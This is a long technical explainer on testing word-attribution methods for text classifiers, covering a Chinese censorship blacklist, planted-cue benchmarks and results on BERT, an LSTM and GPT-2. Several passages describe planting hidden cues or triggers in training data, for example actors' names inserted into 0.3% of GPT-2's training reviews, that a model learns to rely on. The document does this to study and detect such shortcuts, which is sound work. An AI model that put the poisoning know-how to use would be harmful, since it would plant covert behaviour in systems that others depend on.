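The network classified 87% of the test posts correctly. How good this is depends on the share of posts that the blacklist flagged, which Ayers and colleagues do not appear to state. If the blacklist flagged half of them, always guessing the same answer would be right 50% of the time. If it flagged one in five, always guessing "not flagged" would be right 80% of the time, and 87% would be a modest improvement.

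Perfect accuracy was possible in principle, because the label follows from a fixed rule about the text. But Ayers and colleagues cut each post off after 150 tokens. If a post's only blacklisted phrase came later, the network received a flagged post without the phrase that caused the flag. The rest of the 13% must come from entries the network did not learn, or from phrases it wrongly associated with a match.

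The accuracy also seems too high for the five recovered phrases alone to explain. Suppose those phrases account for 35.7% of the flagged posts and half of all posts are flagged. A classifier that detected only these phrases would correctly label every unflagged post and 35.7% of the flagged ones, for an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.357, or about 68%. To reach 87%, it would have to identify many other flagged posts, either from blacklist entries that nobody matched to a filter or from words that tend to accompany blacklisted phrases. With the same 35.7% share, the five phrases alone could produce 87% accuracy only if the blacklist flagged at most about 20% of the posts.

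So the network may well rely on things missing from the list of recovered phrases. One hint of this is that the top phrases of the "party secretary" filter are mixed, so the filter probably helps predict flags that have nothing to do with party secretaries.

### The virus and the institute

One filter's top phrases all name the Wuhan Institute of Virology, although the blacklist entry is "Wuhan virus". In Chinese, the entry is 武汉病毒 and the institute's short name is 武汉病毒所. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that searches for the first string also finds it inside the second, just as an English filter for "rat" would catch "celebration". The overlap is harder to see in translation because English has different words for "virus" and "virology".

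A researcher without the list would have found it plausible that Baidu targeted the institute. Global Voices reports that people on Chinese social media had speculated since late January 2020 that the virus came from the institute's laboratory, and a censor might want to suppress such speculation.

Evidence from other platforms would have appeared to confirm the researcher's interpretation. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020) documents keyword censorship on WeChat, China's most popular messaging app, and YY, a live-streaming platform. YY added "P4 virus lab" to its blacklist on December 31, 2019. WeChat blocked messages that contained both a phrase about "muckraking" the Wuhan virus lab and another about its director's successful history. The researcher would still have been wrong about the rule, despite having a strong filter, a plausible motive and independent support from two other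 companies.

The obvious experiment wouldn't have exposed the mistake. If the researcher submitted pairs of posts to Baidu's service that differed only in whether they named the institute, the service would flag the posts with the name and pass the others, as the wrong theory predicts. The name does cause the flag in these posts, but the theory is wrong about why, so its predictions are wrong for posts that mention the institute in other words or mention the virus without the institute. To separate the two theories, the researcher would need posts like those in the middle two rows of this table. The table assumes that the service looks for the exact string and that no other entry applies.

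| Phrase in the post | Refers to the Wuhan institute? | Contains 武汉病毒? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 武汉病毒所 ("Wuhan Institute of Virology") | yes | yes | yes |
| 武汉的病毒所 ("the virology institute in Wuhan") | yes | no | no |
| 武汉病毒传播 ("the Wuhan virus is spreading") | no | yes | yes |
| 北京病毒所 ("Beijing virology institute") | no | no | no |

Someone who has not considered the string as a possible cause has no particular reason to write the posts in the middle rows. This limits the usual defence of methods that search for influential phrases, that they only need to suggest candidates for later experiments. An experiment can reject a candidate that has no effect, but is less likely to correct one that has the predicted effect for a different reason.

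A match in the table could also be checked by running the network on test sentences. Ayers and colleagues count the filter as a match for "Wuhan virus" because the phrases that activate it contain the string, but a filter that responded only to the institute's name would produce the same top phrases. A filter that had learned the string should respond strongly to "the Wuhan virus is spreading" and weakly to "the virology institute in Wuhan", while one that had learned the institute should do the reverse. The choice of posts might push the filter towards the institute. The collection includes every post by an active user that contains the institute's short name, but it includes posts with other uses of "Wuhan virus" only if they also match a different search term. This effect may be small, since the other terms include common words such as "epidemic".

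Whether this filter counts as a success depends on what recovery means. Ayers and colleagues used the method to find the right place in the text, and could then identify the entry using the list. Without the list, the natural interpretation of the filter is wrong. If recovery meant naming the cause correctly from the top phrases alone, "Wuhan virus" would probably not count, and the network would have found at most four of the ten entries.

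### How fair the comparison is

Ayers and colleagues conclude that their network learns a greater variety of influential phrases than the other methods. On the Weibo data, the evidence for this is largely that the network recovered five entries on the list, while the other methods recovered three and none. Several choices also favoured the network.

The people who matched filters to entries knew what was on the list. Some matches are indisputable, such as the one to Jiang Chaoliang's name, but one of the four matches to "Wuhan virus" depended on reading the rest of the posts. Someone who knows the list and can read beyond the phrase will find more matches than someone who has only the phrase.

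The regression's results seem to have been judged more strictly. One sequence it selected consists of the words "Hubei", "Vice Governor" and "Response". The blacklist has an entry that Ayers and colleagues translate as "Deputy Governor", which means the same as "Vice Governor", but they do not credit the regression with finding it. If they did, the score would be five to four. It would be fairer to have people name the filters and the selected sequences before they see the blacklist, then have someone else compare the names with the entries. Adding some false entries, perhaps from another platform's blacklist, would show how many matches occur by chance.

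The competing methods also worked with a smaller vocabulary than the network, which had no frequency threshold. The topic-like model could use only words that occurred at least 400 times, or about once in every 71 posts, and the regression could use only three-word sequences that occurred at least 200 times.

The fixed length of three words is the more serious restriction. If a two-word entry occurs 600 times and five different words follow it equally often, each three-word sequence occurs only 120 times, which is below the threshold. The entry then disappears from that part of the regression's vocabulary, even though it is common. A regression that also counted pairs of words would not have this problem, and it might have avoided the confusion over the institute. The pair "Wuhan virus" occurs in every post that this entry flags, whether or not the post mentions the institute, so it predicts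 the flags better than the longer name does. Miratrix and Ackerman's method would have been a stronger method to compare against.

A blacklist of fixed strings should suit regression better than it suits the network, but the network found more entries. The network may be good at this task too, or the difference may be due only to the thresholds' effect on the regression. We can't determine which from Ayers and colleagues' results.

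Better settings, however, would probably not have improved the topic-like model's score. Even if one of its themes included both "Wuhan" and "virus", the theme would not show that the two words must be next to each other. A score of zero confirms that such a model is the wrong tool for finding a fixed string, but it is weak evidence of how well the model finds broader themes.

### Herbal medicine as a false lead

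Both competing methods also picked up words about herbal medicine, probably because of a news story. On January 31, 2020, the Shanghai Institute of Materia Medica and the Wuhan Institute of Virology announced that Shuanghuanglian, a common herbal flu remedy, could inhibit the new coronavirus (Zhang, 2020, *Buying, taking drug under study for new virus discouraged*; University of Hong Kong, *Shuanghuanglian Oral Liquid*). People rushed to buy it overnight. A Chinese post that repeated the news and named the Wuhan institute would contain "Wuhan virus", and Baidu's blacklist would flag it. Words about the remedy therefore predicted flags well even though they weren't on the list.

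This is the problem of "candlelight" and "vigil" again, in real data. The announcement is a confounder because it led people to write about both the remedy and the institute. Someone without the blacklist might have inferred that Baidu censors news about traditional medicine, and even invented a motive for it. An experiment would have revealed the mistake. If the researcher added the remedy's name to an ordinary post, the service would not flag it unless the name was on the list for some other reason.

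The story also shows how blunt the rule is. The institutes made the announcement and state media reported it, so a post repeating it was hardly subversive. Operators of such lists seem to know about this problem. Citizen Lab found that YY removed five of its 45 new entries after about six weeks, including "virus infected" and "pneumonia patient". The researchers suspect that these entries were broad enough to block too many ordinary conversations.

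### Rules that need several terms

Entries that require two terms, such as "inaction" and "local government", are harder to find and to score. A method that reports only "inaction" has found part of the rule, but someone relying on that result would wrongly expect the blacklist to flag every post with the word.

Rules that combine several words are a larger part of the problem on some other platforms, such as WeChat. Any single keyword on YY's blacklist blocks a message, but WeChat's rules can have several components and block a message only if it contains all of them. Citizen Lab found 516 blocked combinations related to COVID between January 1 and February 15, 2020. One was "pneumonia", "Li Keqiang" (then the premier), "Wuhan", "premier" and "Beijing". Each of these words must have been common in ordinary news at the time, and a message with only four of them would pass this rule. A list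 of influential phrases could contain all five words, and the reader would still not know what WeChat blocks. The methods therefore probably do better on Baidu's list than they would on one like WeChat's.

Citizen Lab discovered these rules without training a classifier. Its researchers sent the text of news articles to a WeChat group chat from one account and used another to check whether the messages arrived. When a message didn't arrive, they kept shortening it until they had the smallest piece of text that WeChat would still block. The same procedure would quickly resolve the confusion over the institute in Baidu's service. Cutting the last character from 武汉病毒所 leaves the string that the service flags, and if one more character is cut, the service should no longer flag it.

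Shortening texts works only if the researcher can submit new texts and see the result. Baidu's service made a good test case because Ayers and colleagues could do this with it. Their method is meant for situations in which a researcher has only a record of past decisions, or needs another human participant for every new decision. A direct experiment would have worked better on the blacklist, but that is no argument against the method, because the blacklist is a stand-in for those situations.

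Ayers and colleagues published the test in August 2024, and no later study appears to have repeated it or used the labelled posts to test another method. The counts of five, three and none come from one sample of posts and one company's list. A second test would not be hard to set up, because YY stores its blacklist inside the app and Citizen Lab has decoded every version since February 2015. Anyone with a collection of Chinese messages could label them by searching for those keywords, and would then know every cause, including the keywords that matched only a few messages.

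## How can a known cause be planted in a dataset, and how is recovery scored?

The Weibo blacklist showed which phrases triggered a flag, but not which ones the network relied on to predict it. A researcher who plants a cue can know both, because they choose what determines the label. Making sure the classifier uses the cue is harder, but it is necessary because a method shouldn't be penalized for leaving out a word that the classifier ignores.

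### Why a correlated word is not enough

Suppose a researcher adds the word "lantern" to every positive film review in a dataset and to no negative one. The word predicts the label perfectly, but words like "wonderful" and "dull" still predict it fairly well. If a classifier trained on these reviews is 95% accurate, it may be using "lantern" or only the reviews' original wording. Its accuracy would show that it uses "lantern" only if it exceeded p*, the highest accuracy any classifier could reach without the added word, and nobody knows p* for natural text.

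Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier image test, which paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds and treated the background as the correct explanation. They found that a classifier trained on those pictures was highly accurate when given only the background, but also when given only the animal. An explanation that pointed to the animal might therefore have been correct, but the test would have marked it wrong.

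Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, face the same difficulty with text. They pick two words at random, find every review that contains both, and give all of these reviews whichever label was less common among them, leaving the texts unchanged. Before scoring any method, they require the trained classifier to agree with this rule on at least 90% of such reviews. They acknowledge that the classifier could do so by using some other word that tends to accompany the chosen ones. To make such cases affect all methods about equally, they repeat the procedure with new words and average the results. That may be good enough for comparing two methods, but the scores themselves remain hard to interpret, because a method that finds 70% of the chosen words may have missed the rest, or the classifier may not have been using them.

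### Labels that the text cannot predict

Zhou and colleagues first weaken the link between the original text and the label by keeping each label with probability r and otherwise flipping it, independently of the text. They then edit the text to match the new label, for example by inserting a cue if the new label is positive. The cue can predict the label perfectly, while the rest of the text predicts it with accuracy limited by r.

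To see how well that is, take any classifier that has no access to the cue, and let a be the share of texts for which it gives the original label. It gets the new label right in two cases: it gives the original label and the draw kept it, or it gives the opposite label and the draw flipped it. Since the draw is independent of the text, the probabilities multiply:

accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·(1 − r)

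This is a weighted average of r and 1 − r, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The cap is therefore p* = max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.7, a classifier that judges the original sentiment perfectly gets 70% of the new labels right, and one that judges it with 90% accuracy gets 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. With r = 0.5, every classifier without the cue gets 50%, however good it is. Nothing in the argument depends on the type or size of the network. A classifier whose expected accuracy is above the cap must therefore be using the cue. (With more than two labels, the cap is the largest of the probabilities that a given old label becomes a given new one.)

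On a finite test set, a classifier can still beat the cap by luck. Each text gives a classifier without the cue at most a p* chance of being right, so the probability that it gets k or more of N texts right is at most

Σₙ₌ₖᴺ C(N, n) · p*ⁿ · (1 − p*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ,

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n texts out of N. At a cap of 0.5, 120 or more correct answers out of 200 have a probability of about 0.003. The same 60% accuracy on only 50 texts has a probability of about 0.10, which proves little. The bound also assumes that the researcher chose the classifier before looking at the test results. Someone who trains 20 classifiers and reports the one with the best test score has up to a 6% chance of seeing 120 correct answers by luck.

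In practice, the margin over the cap is usually very large. In their text experiments, Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Their classifier labeled over 97% of 1,000 test reviews correctly. If its accuracy were capped at 50%, the probability of scoring that high would be below 10⁻²⁴⁰.

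A harder version of the dataset adds decoys. In one half of each review, the articles follow the label as before, while in the other half they are all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. A method that highlights articles in both halves identifies the kind of word that matters, but not which articles the classifier needs.

Accuracy slightly above the cap proves only that the classifier uses the cue to some extent. If labels are random (r = 0.5) and accuracy is near 100%, the classifier must rely almost entirely on the cue, so the cue should get nearly all the credit. For r between 0.5 and 1, there is no agreed correct split. Zhou and colleagues calculate one from Shapley values. For a perfect classifier, it gives the cue at least 1.5 − r of the credit, which is at least 80% when r = 0.7. But when r = 1 (no labels flipped), the same formula gives the cue at least half the credit even if the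 classifier ignores it, because the cue alone would still identify the label. Zhou and colleagues call this somewhat counterintuitive and leave open whether it is reasonable.

### A missing cue is also evidence

If "lantern" appears only in positive reviews, a classifier can recognise a negative review by the word's absence. If it does, no word in the negative review caused the prediction, but an attribution method can score only those words.

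*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in image classifiers. A network may identify an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks the snout of another breed, and standard attribution methods can't highlight a feature that is absent. The paper suggests computing the attribution for one class on examples of the others. For the reviews, this would mean measuring how much each word of a *positive* review counts towards a negative prediction. A large negative score for "lantern" would show that the classifier treats the word's absence as a sign of a negative review.

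Even when each label has its own cue, a classifier can still rely on the absence of a cue. Zhou and colleagues describe pictures with a watermark on the top edge if the label is positive and on the bottom edge if it is negative. A classifier could use only the top edge and predict "negative" whenever it is empty. For a negative picture, the empty top edge is then the correct explanation, but a test that accepts only the visible watermark would reject it. Zhou and colleagues therefore count as correct every place where any of the possible cues could have appeared. The beer reviews suit this rule well because every article is either "a" or "the", so each place where a cue could appear holds a word that a method can score.

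The rest of the input must also not reveal whether the cue is present. In the earlier image tests, cutting out the animal left a dog-shaped hole, which was as informative to a classifier as the dog itself. Text has less obvious versions of this problem. Inserting a one-word cue only in positive reviews makes them one word longer, and if the software cuts every review at a fixed length, the cue also pushes the last word off the end of long reviews.

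### Adding cues to a real task

A classifier trained on random labels never learns to judge beer reviews. Bastings and colleagues wanted one that still does its ordinary job and has picked up a bad habit as well, since that is what a developer would be looking for. They keep the original dataset and add texts with planted cues to it. The cues are made of special tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, and come in three types:

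- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The second and third types imitate cues such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where the "3" means nothing by itself and the order matters.

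Bastings and colleagues make each new example by copying a random text from the dataset, inserting the tokens of a randomly chosen cue at random positions and setting the label to match. This makes the dataset 20% larger, so about one training text in six has a cue that decides its label. For the two-token types, they also insert just one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label. A classifier that reacted to one token alone would get some of those texts wrong.

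They then make two checks on a test set in which every text has a cue. The classifier trained on the mixed data should be nearly 100% accurate, and a control model, the same kind of network trained only on the original data, should do no better than chance. Across three datasets, three cue types and two kinds of network, the classifiers trained on mixed data were always at least 99.7% accurate, and the control models all scored 50%. Learning the cues lowered accuracy on the original test sets by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

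This argument depends mainly on the random choice of cue, which makes the new label independent of the copied text, just as if Zhou and colleagues had reassigned the labels with r = 0.5. The 50% cap therefore applies to these test texts too, and accuracy near 100% proves that the classifier uses the cue. A control model at chance would be weaker evidence by itself, since a network that never saw the new labels could miss a pattern that training on them would have revealed. In one dataset, only 9% of the comments are toxic, and a control that always answered "not toxic" would also score 50% on a balanced test. The control is still useful for catching mistakes, such as new labels that accidentally follow the old ones.

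Mixing in ordinary texts also helps rule out the possibility that a classifier looks only for "#1" and treats its absence as label 0. Such a classifier would give label 0 to every ordinary film review and get only half of them right, since half are positive. The actual classifiers got at least 87% right, so they must also recognise "#0".

The checks can't establish that the cue matters more to the prediction than every other word in every text. In about half the test texts, the cue agrees with the original label of the review it was inserted in, so a word like "wonderful" may contribute to a prediction that "#1" would have determined on its own. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with cues that always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results. Sippy and colleagues take a similar precaution by scoring methods only on reviews whose label their rule had changed.

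### Three scores that can disagree

Let C be the set of k cue words in a text, and let sᵢ be the attribution score of word i. Bastings and colleagues use the first two of these measures, and Zhou and colleagues the third:

- Precision at k is the fraction of the k highest-scored words that belong to C, averaged over all texts.
- Mean rank is the position of the lowest-ranked word in C, averaged over all texts. It tells a developer how far down the list to read to find the whole cue.
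- Share of attribution is Σ|sᵢ| over the words in C, divided by Σ|sᵢ| over all words.

Suppose a 200-word text contains an ordered pair of cue words, so k = 2. Method A ranks one cue word first and the other fortieth. It gives the first cue word a score of 0.60, each of the 38 words ranked between the cues 0.01, the second cue word 0.005, and the remaining 160 words 0.015 in total. Precision at 2 is ½, since one of the top two words is a cue. The rank is 40, and the share of attribution is 0.60 + 0.005 = 60.5%. The table compares A with two other invented methods. B ranks the cue words first and second but spreads most of its total score over the rest of the text, and C ranks two irrelevant words above the cue words.

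| Method | Positions of the cue words | Scores of the cue words | Precision at 2 | Rank | Share of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 40 | 0.60 and 0.005 | 0.5 | 40 | 60.5% |
| B | 1 and 2 | 0.10 and 0.10 | 1 | 2 | 20% |
| C | 3 and 4 | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0 | 4 | 30% |

A is the best method and B the worst by share of attribution, while B is the best and C the worst by precision. Yet a reader would find the whole cue in the first four words of C's list, and would probably give up on A's list long before the fortieth word. Of the three measures, only rank reflects how far down the list a reader must go to find the whole cue. Such cases occur in practice. On one test, Bastings and colleagues found two gradient-based scores with nearly equal precision, 0.56 and 0.60, but mean ranks of 13 and 21.

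Rank also has weaknesses. A few bad texts can dominate the average. If a method ranks both cue words at the top in 95 texts out of 100, but the last cue word ranks 202nd in the other five, its mean rank is 12, even though no single text has a rank near that. Rank also grows with text length. If the scores are random, the last of k cue words in a text of n words appears on average at position k(n + 1)/(k + 1), which is 134 for the text in the table. When Bastings and colleagues tested long film reviews, random scores gave a mean rank of 120 for single tokens and about 161 for the two-token cues, as the formula predicts for texts of roughly 240 tokens. A mean rank of 20 would be much better than random on those reviews but worse than random on their shortest texts.

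The share of attribution also needs a baseline. Articles make up 7.9% of the words in the beer reviews, so a method that scored every word equally would give them 7.9% of the attribution.

The right measure depends on the planted rule. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) write each of 1,610 sentences in a male, a female and a non-binary version and train classifiers to tell the versions apart. A classifier that ignored the altered words would give all three versions the same label and be right about only one. The sentence "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat" has two cue words, "she" and "her", but a classifier needs only one of them. Wilming and colleagues therefore score methods by the share of attribution that falls on the cue words, which they call mass accuracy. In their example, a method that gives 0.9 to one of two cue words and nothing to the other scores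 0.9. This is fair when either word is enough, but a classifier needs both words of an ordered pair, so the same score would hide a serious omission there, as it does for method A.

For methods that return only a rationale, without scores, Zhou and colleagues measure precision (the fraction of selected words that are cues) and recall (the fraction of cues that are selected). Recall alone is not enough, because a rationale containing the whole text would score 100%.

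### What each design gives up

The two protocols offer nearly the same guarantee, but they are unrealistic in different ways. Zhou and colleagues use random labels, so they know that the cue is all there is to learn and can expect almost all of the attribution to fall on it. The cue can also consist of ordinary words in ordinary places. But the classifier has no real task, and a method that works on it might fail when thousands of other words matter as well. Bastings and colleagues give their classifiers a real task, but their cues are strange tokens that are scattered at random through the text and always indicate the correct label. A developer who saw "#1" at the top of a list would immediately recognise it as an artefact, but would be much less likely to recognise "the" as one.

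In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand, so they know the rule each network follows without having to infer it from accuracy. These networks process short tables of numbers, however. For text, Lee and colleagues also plant a trigger, and they score methods by the share of attribution the trigger receives.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) consider earlier planted cues "extreme cases" and use the names of actors in film reviews instead. In one experiment, names planted in only 0.3% of the training reviews were enough to influence GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. When they replaced the original actor in positive reviews with one whom the training data linked to negative reviews, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%. Even when the names were rarer and each appeared with the opposite label a fifth of the time,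 accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on reviews whose label didn't match the name's usual one.

This realism means that the cue's effect is known only on average. The name changed the answer for at least 30% of positive reviews, but nobody knows how much it mattered in the reviews the model still got right. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore don't require the name to rank first. They score each review once with the planted name and once with a random one, and measure how often a planted name gets a higher score than a random name, where 50% is chance. A method could get a perfect result and still rank "boring" above the actor's name in every review.

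## Which word-scoring methods find planted words?

Bastings and colleagues used their planted cues to compare four common ways of giving each word an attribution score. All four measure how the classifier's output responds when a word changes. Three use the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change, and the fourth hides whole words.

### Four ways to score a word

A neural classifier represents each token i as a vector xᵢ, a list of several hundred numbers. Let f be the classifier's output for the label it predicts, before it converts that output to a probability. The gradient gᵢ is a list of the same length as xᵢ. Each of its entries gives the rate at which f would change if the matching number in xᵢ rose slightly. The methods turn this information into a single score sᵢ as follows:

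- The gradient norm is sᵢ = ‖gᵢ‖ = √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + …), the length of the gradient. It is large if some small change to the vector would move the output a lot. It is never negative, so it can't tell whether a word counts for or against the label.
- Gradient times input is sᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ, which multiplies each number in the vector by its rate of change and adds up the results. If f were linear, this would be the exact drop in f from replacing xᵢ with zeros.
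- Integrated gradients is sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of gᵢ at m points on the straight line from b to x). The baseline b is an input meant to contain no information, such as all zeros or a row of mask symbols.
- LIME makes copies of the text with random tokens hidden and records the classifier's prediction for each. It then fits the linear model w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ to those predictions, where zᵢ is 1 if the copy keeps token i and 0 if not. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit, and the score is sᵢ = wᵢ.

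The filter that blocks any message containing "candlelight" or "vigil" shows how these methods can differ. Let a and b be 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if not, and let the classifier's output be min(1, a + b). When both words are present, a + b is 2, so a slight change to either a or b leaves the output at 1. The gradient is 0, and both the gradient norm and gradient times input give each word a score of 0. Integrated gradients raises a and b together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each word is 1 until a and b reach ½ and 0 after that, so it averages ½ and each word scores ½. LIME also gives each word ½ if it weights all four combinations of the words equally, because the average output is 1 when a given word is present and ½ when it is absent.

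Researchers call this flattening saturation, and integrated gradients was designed to handle it. Its scores also add up exactly to f(x) − f(b), a property Sarpong and Commey call completeness. In theory, it looks like a clear improvement on the plain gradient.

### Results for BERT and an LSTM

Bastings and colleagues (2021) tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one word at a time, on three datasets: SST2 (film-review sentences of about 20 tokens), IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments of varying length). Precision is the share of the top-ranked tokens that belonged to the cue, and the table gives its range over the three datasets. The LIME results are for the version that uses 3,000 copies and replaces hidden tokens with an "unknown word" symbol. For integrated gradients, the baseline is the mask symbol for BERT and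 zeros for the LSTM.

| Network and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
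| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

On BERT, the simplest method, the gradient norm, was the best. Its lowest score, 0.87 on IMDB, implies that it put both cue tokens in the top two places in at least 74% of the reviews. Saturation evidently did little harm. Even when the output is nearly flat, a cue token still ranks first if its gradient is larger than the others.

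The same method did poorly on the LSTM. Its precision on two-token cues was about 0.5, probably because it usually found one token and missed the other. On Toxicity, the second token of a "token in context" cue ranked 26th on average. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because BERT has residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, but they did not test this.

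A test with only one kind of cue can miss a method's failures. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token cue in all three datasets. But when the cue was a token in context, its precision on IMDB fell to 0.35, so in at least 30% of the reviews neither cue token ranked in the top two.

Of the four methods, only LIME never scored below 0.59 on either network, so it may be the safest choice for an untested network. However, it is slow, because each explanation in the table required 3,000 runs of the classifier.

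All these figures come from a single run, with one classifier trained for each combination of network, dataset and cue, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance. The gap between the gradient norm and gradient times input on BERT is less likely to be due to chance, since it appears in all nine classifiers and is always at least 0.4.

### Small choices that reverse the verdict

Some researchers turn the gradient into a score by averaging its entries instead of taking its length, which lets positive and negative entries cancel. For the gradient (0.6, −0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the length is about 1, but the average is 0. On BERT, averaging lowered precision from 0.87–1.00 to 0.34–0.46 and turned the best method into one of the worst. Adding up absolute values worked as well as taking the length.

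Pezeshkpour and colleagues' gradient scores found single-token cues in SST2 only 12–13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues think this is because that team averaged the entries, both for the plain gradient and for integrated gradients. Averaging is probably part of the reason, but it can't easily be the only one, because Bastings and colleagues' own averaged gradient still reached 0.41 on single tokens in the same dataset. The two experiments must have differed in some other way too.

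For integrated gradients, the critical choice is the baseline. With single-token cues on BERT, a baseline of padding symbols (which normally fill up short texts) gave the best precision on SST2 and the worst on IMDB:

| Baseline | SST2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Mask symbols | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Padding symbols | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The figures for zeros are identical to those for gradient times input in all nine combinations of dataset and cue, so averaging over 100 or even 1,000 points added nothing. This is possibly because BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size before its first layer. Shrinking a vector towards zero would then barely affect the rest of the network, and the points along the way would be uninformative. That would also explain why gradient times input fails on BERT, since multiplying gᵢ by xᵢ measures the effect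 of this kind of shrinking.

The results of integrated gradients also depend on whether it explains the raw output f or the probability σ(f). With the mask baseline, switching to probabilities lowered precision on Toxicity's single tokens from 0.69 to 0.28. The switch made no noticeable difference to the other gradient methods because, by the chain rule, it multiplies each token's gradient gᵢ by σ′(f), which is the same for every token at any one point and so cannot change their order. Integrated gradients averages over many points, and σ′(f) gives most weight to those where the classifier is undecided, which may be uninformative about the finished text.

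LIME's precision depends on how it hides words. On SST2 with tokens in context, its precision on BERT was 0.88 with the "unknown word" symbol but 0.62 with the mask symbol. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because training on the task included unknown words but never the mask. Precision also depends on the number of copies. On ordered pairs in IMDB, it was 0.44 with 100 copies, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. The low score with 100 copies is to be expected, because 100 predictions cannot determine separate weights for about 240 tokens.

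A developer looking for an unknown cue cannot tell from the scores which of these settings is right. However, the developer can run the same planted-cue test on the network they are studying and keep the settings that find the planted cues.

### Later tests on BERT

Not all the evidence supports the advice to use the gradient norm on BERT. In the test with male, female and non-binary versions of the same sentences, Wilming and colleagues found that integrated gradients did better than seven other methods, including the plain gradient, on every version of BERT they trained.

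This may be because they scored methods by the share of attribution on the gendered words, whereas Bastings and colleagues looked at rank. The gradient norm gives every word a positive score, so it can rank the cue first even when most of the total score falls on other words.

Wilming and colleagues also define a correct answer as a word that is statistically associated with the label, whether or not the classifier uses it. On BERT, none of the eight methods did as well as the covariance between word frequencies and the label, a score computed without the classifier. Gradient times input was the best method on a small network with a single attention layer, which they trained from scratch. This result does agree with the earlier tests, in which the method worked for single tokens on the LSTM but not on BERT.

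Tests with planted cues also don't show how a method behaves when there is nothing to find. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) studied this case in *Explanation Bias is a Product* by training BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 20-token strings with random labels. The classifiers did no better than chance, so no token or position was useful. An unbiased method should therefore rank each of the 20 positions highest about equally often. But on ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first position. Integrated gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas.

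This doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. A classifier trained on noise may really depend on its first token, even though that doesn't help it. But the six methods that Kamp and colleagues tested produced different scoring patterns on the same classifiers, so the classifiers can't be the only source of those patterns. The patterns also varied among ten training runs by more than random rankings would, which is another reason not to rely on small differences from a single run.

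### Actors' names in GPT-2

Eshuijs and colleagues used planted actors' names both to compare scoring methods and to study how GPT-2 processes such a cue. They cut each IMDB review to two sentences, around an actor's name where possible, and paired one actor with each label. They then trained GPT-2 on 24,862 of these shortened reviews. When the planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model relied on them almost completely and misclassified nearly every review containing a name that was paired with the opposite label.

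To find the parts of the network responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching. They ran the model on a review with the planted name and again on the same review with a random name. They then copied the activity of one component from the second run into the first and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the two labels. Two groups of components stood out:

- The first layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, appears to add information associated with the name.
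- A few attention heads in the last layers copy this information to the position where the model produces its answer. Eshuijs and colleagues call them label heads.

They tested this explanation by copying only the activity along this route from a run with the negative actor's name into a run with a random name. In positive reviews, the negative actor's name lowered accuracy from 83% to 64%, and the copied activity alone lowered it to 72%. This route therefore accounts for a little over half of the effect, and the rest must pass through other parts of the network.

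Their own scoring method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), follows from this finding. It selects the heads whose output favours one label over the other by more than a threshold, and gives token i the score

sᵢ = Σₕ Aₕ(i) · D(xᵢWₕ),

where Aₕ(i) is the attention that head h pays to the token from the answer position, xᵢWₕ is what the head would copy from the token (with xᵢ now taken from just before that head's layer), and D is the degree to which this favours one label. An attention weight alone would show only how strongly a head draws on a token. The second factor adds whether the copied information matters for the label.

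HTA and LIME were about equally good at scoring planted names higher than random ones, and both beat integrated gradients. HTA did better on Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. This matters to a developer who must set a threshold for suspicious scores after seeing only a few examples. HTA also needs only one run of the model.

The comparison favours HTA somewhat, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how the same kind of model handles the same kind of cue. They caution that other cues may work differently. A network that uses context may also gather information at a later token, such as the final full stop, and HTA would then credit the full stop. In a review ending in "Rating: 4/10", HTA gave its highest score to "10", LIME to "vampire" and integrated gradients to "annoy". HTA's choice is the most plausible,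 but nobody knows which token the model relied on.

Weak cues may also be harder for HTA. As the planted names became rarer in training, their effect spread over more components, until the most important head no longer distinguished them from random names. Natural cues are probably often weak in this way.

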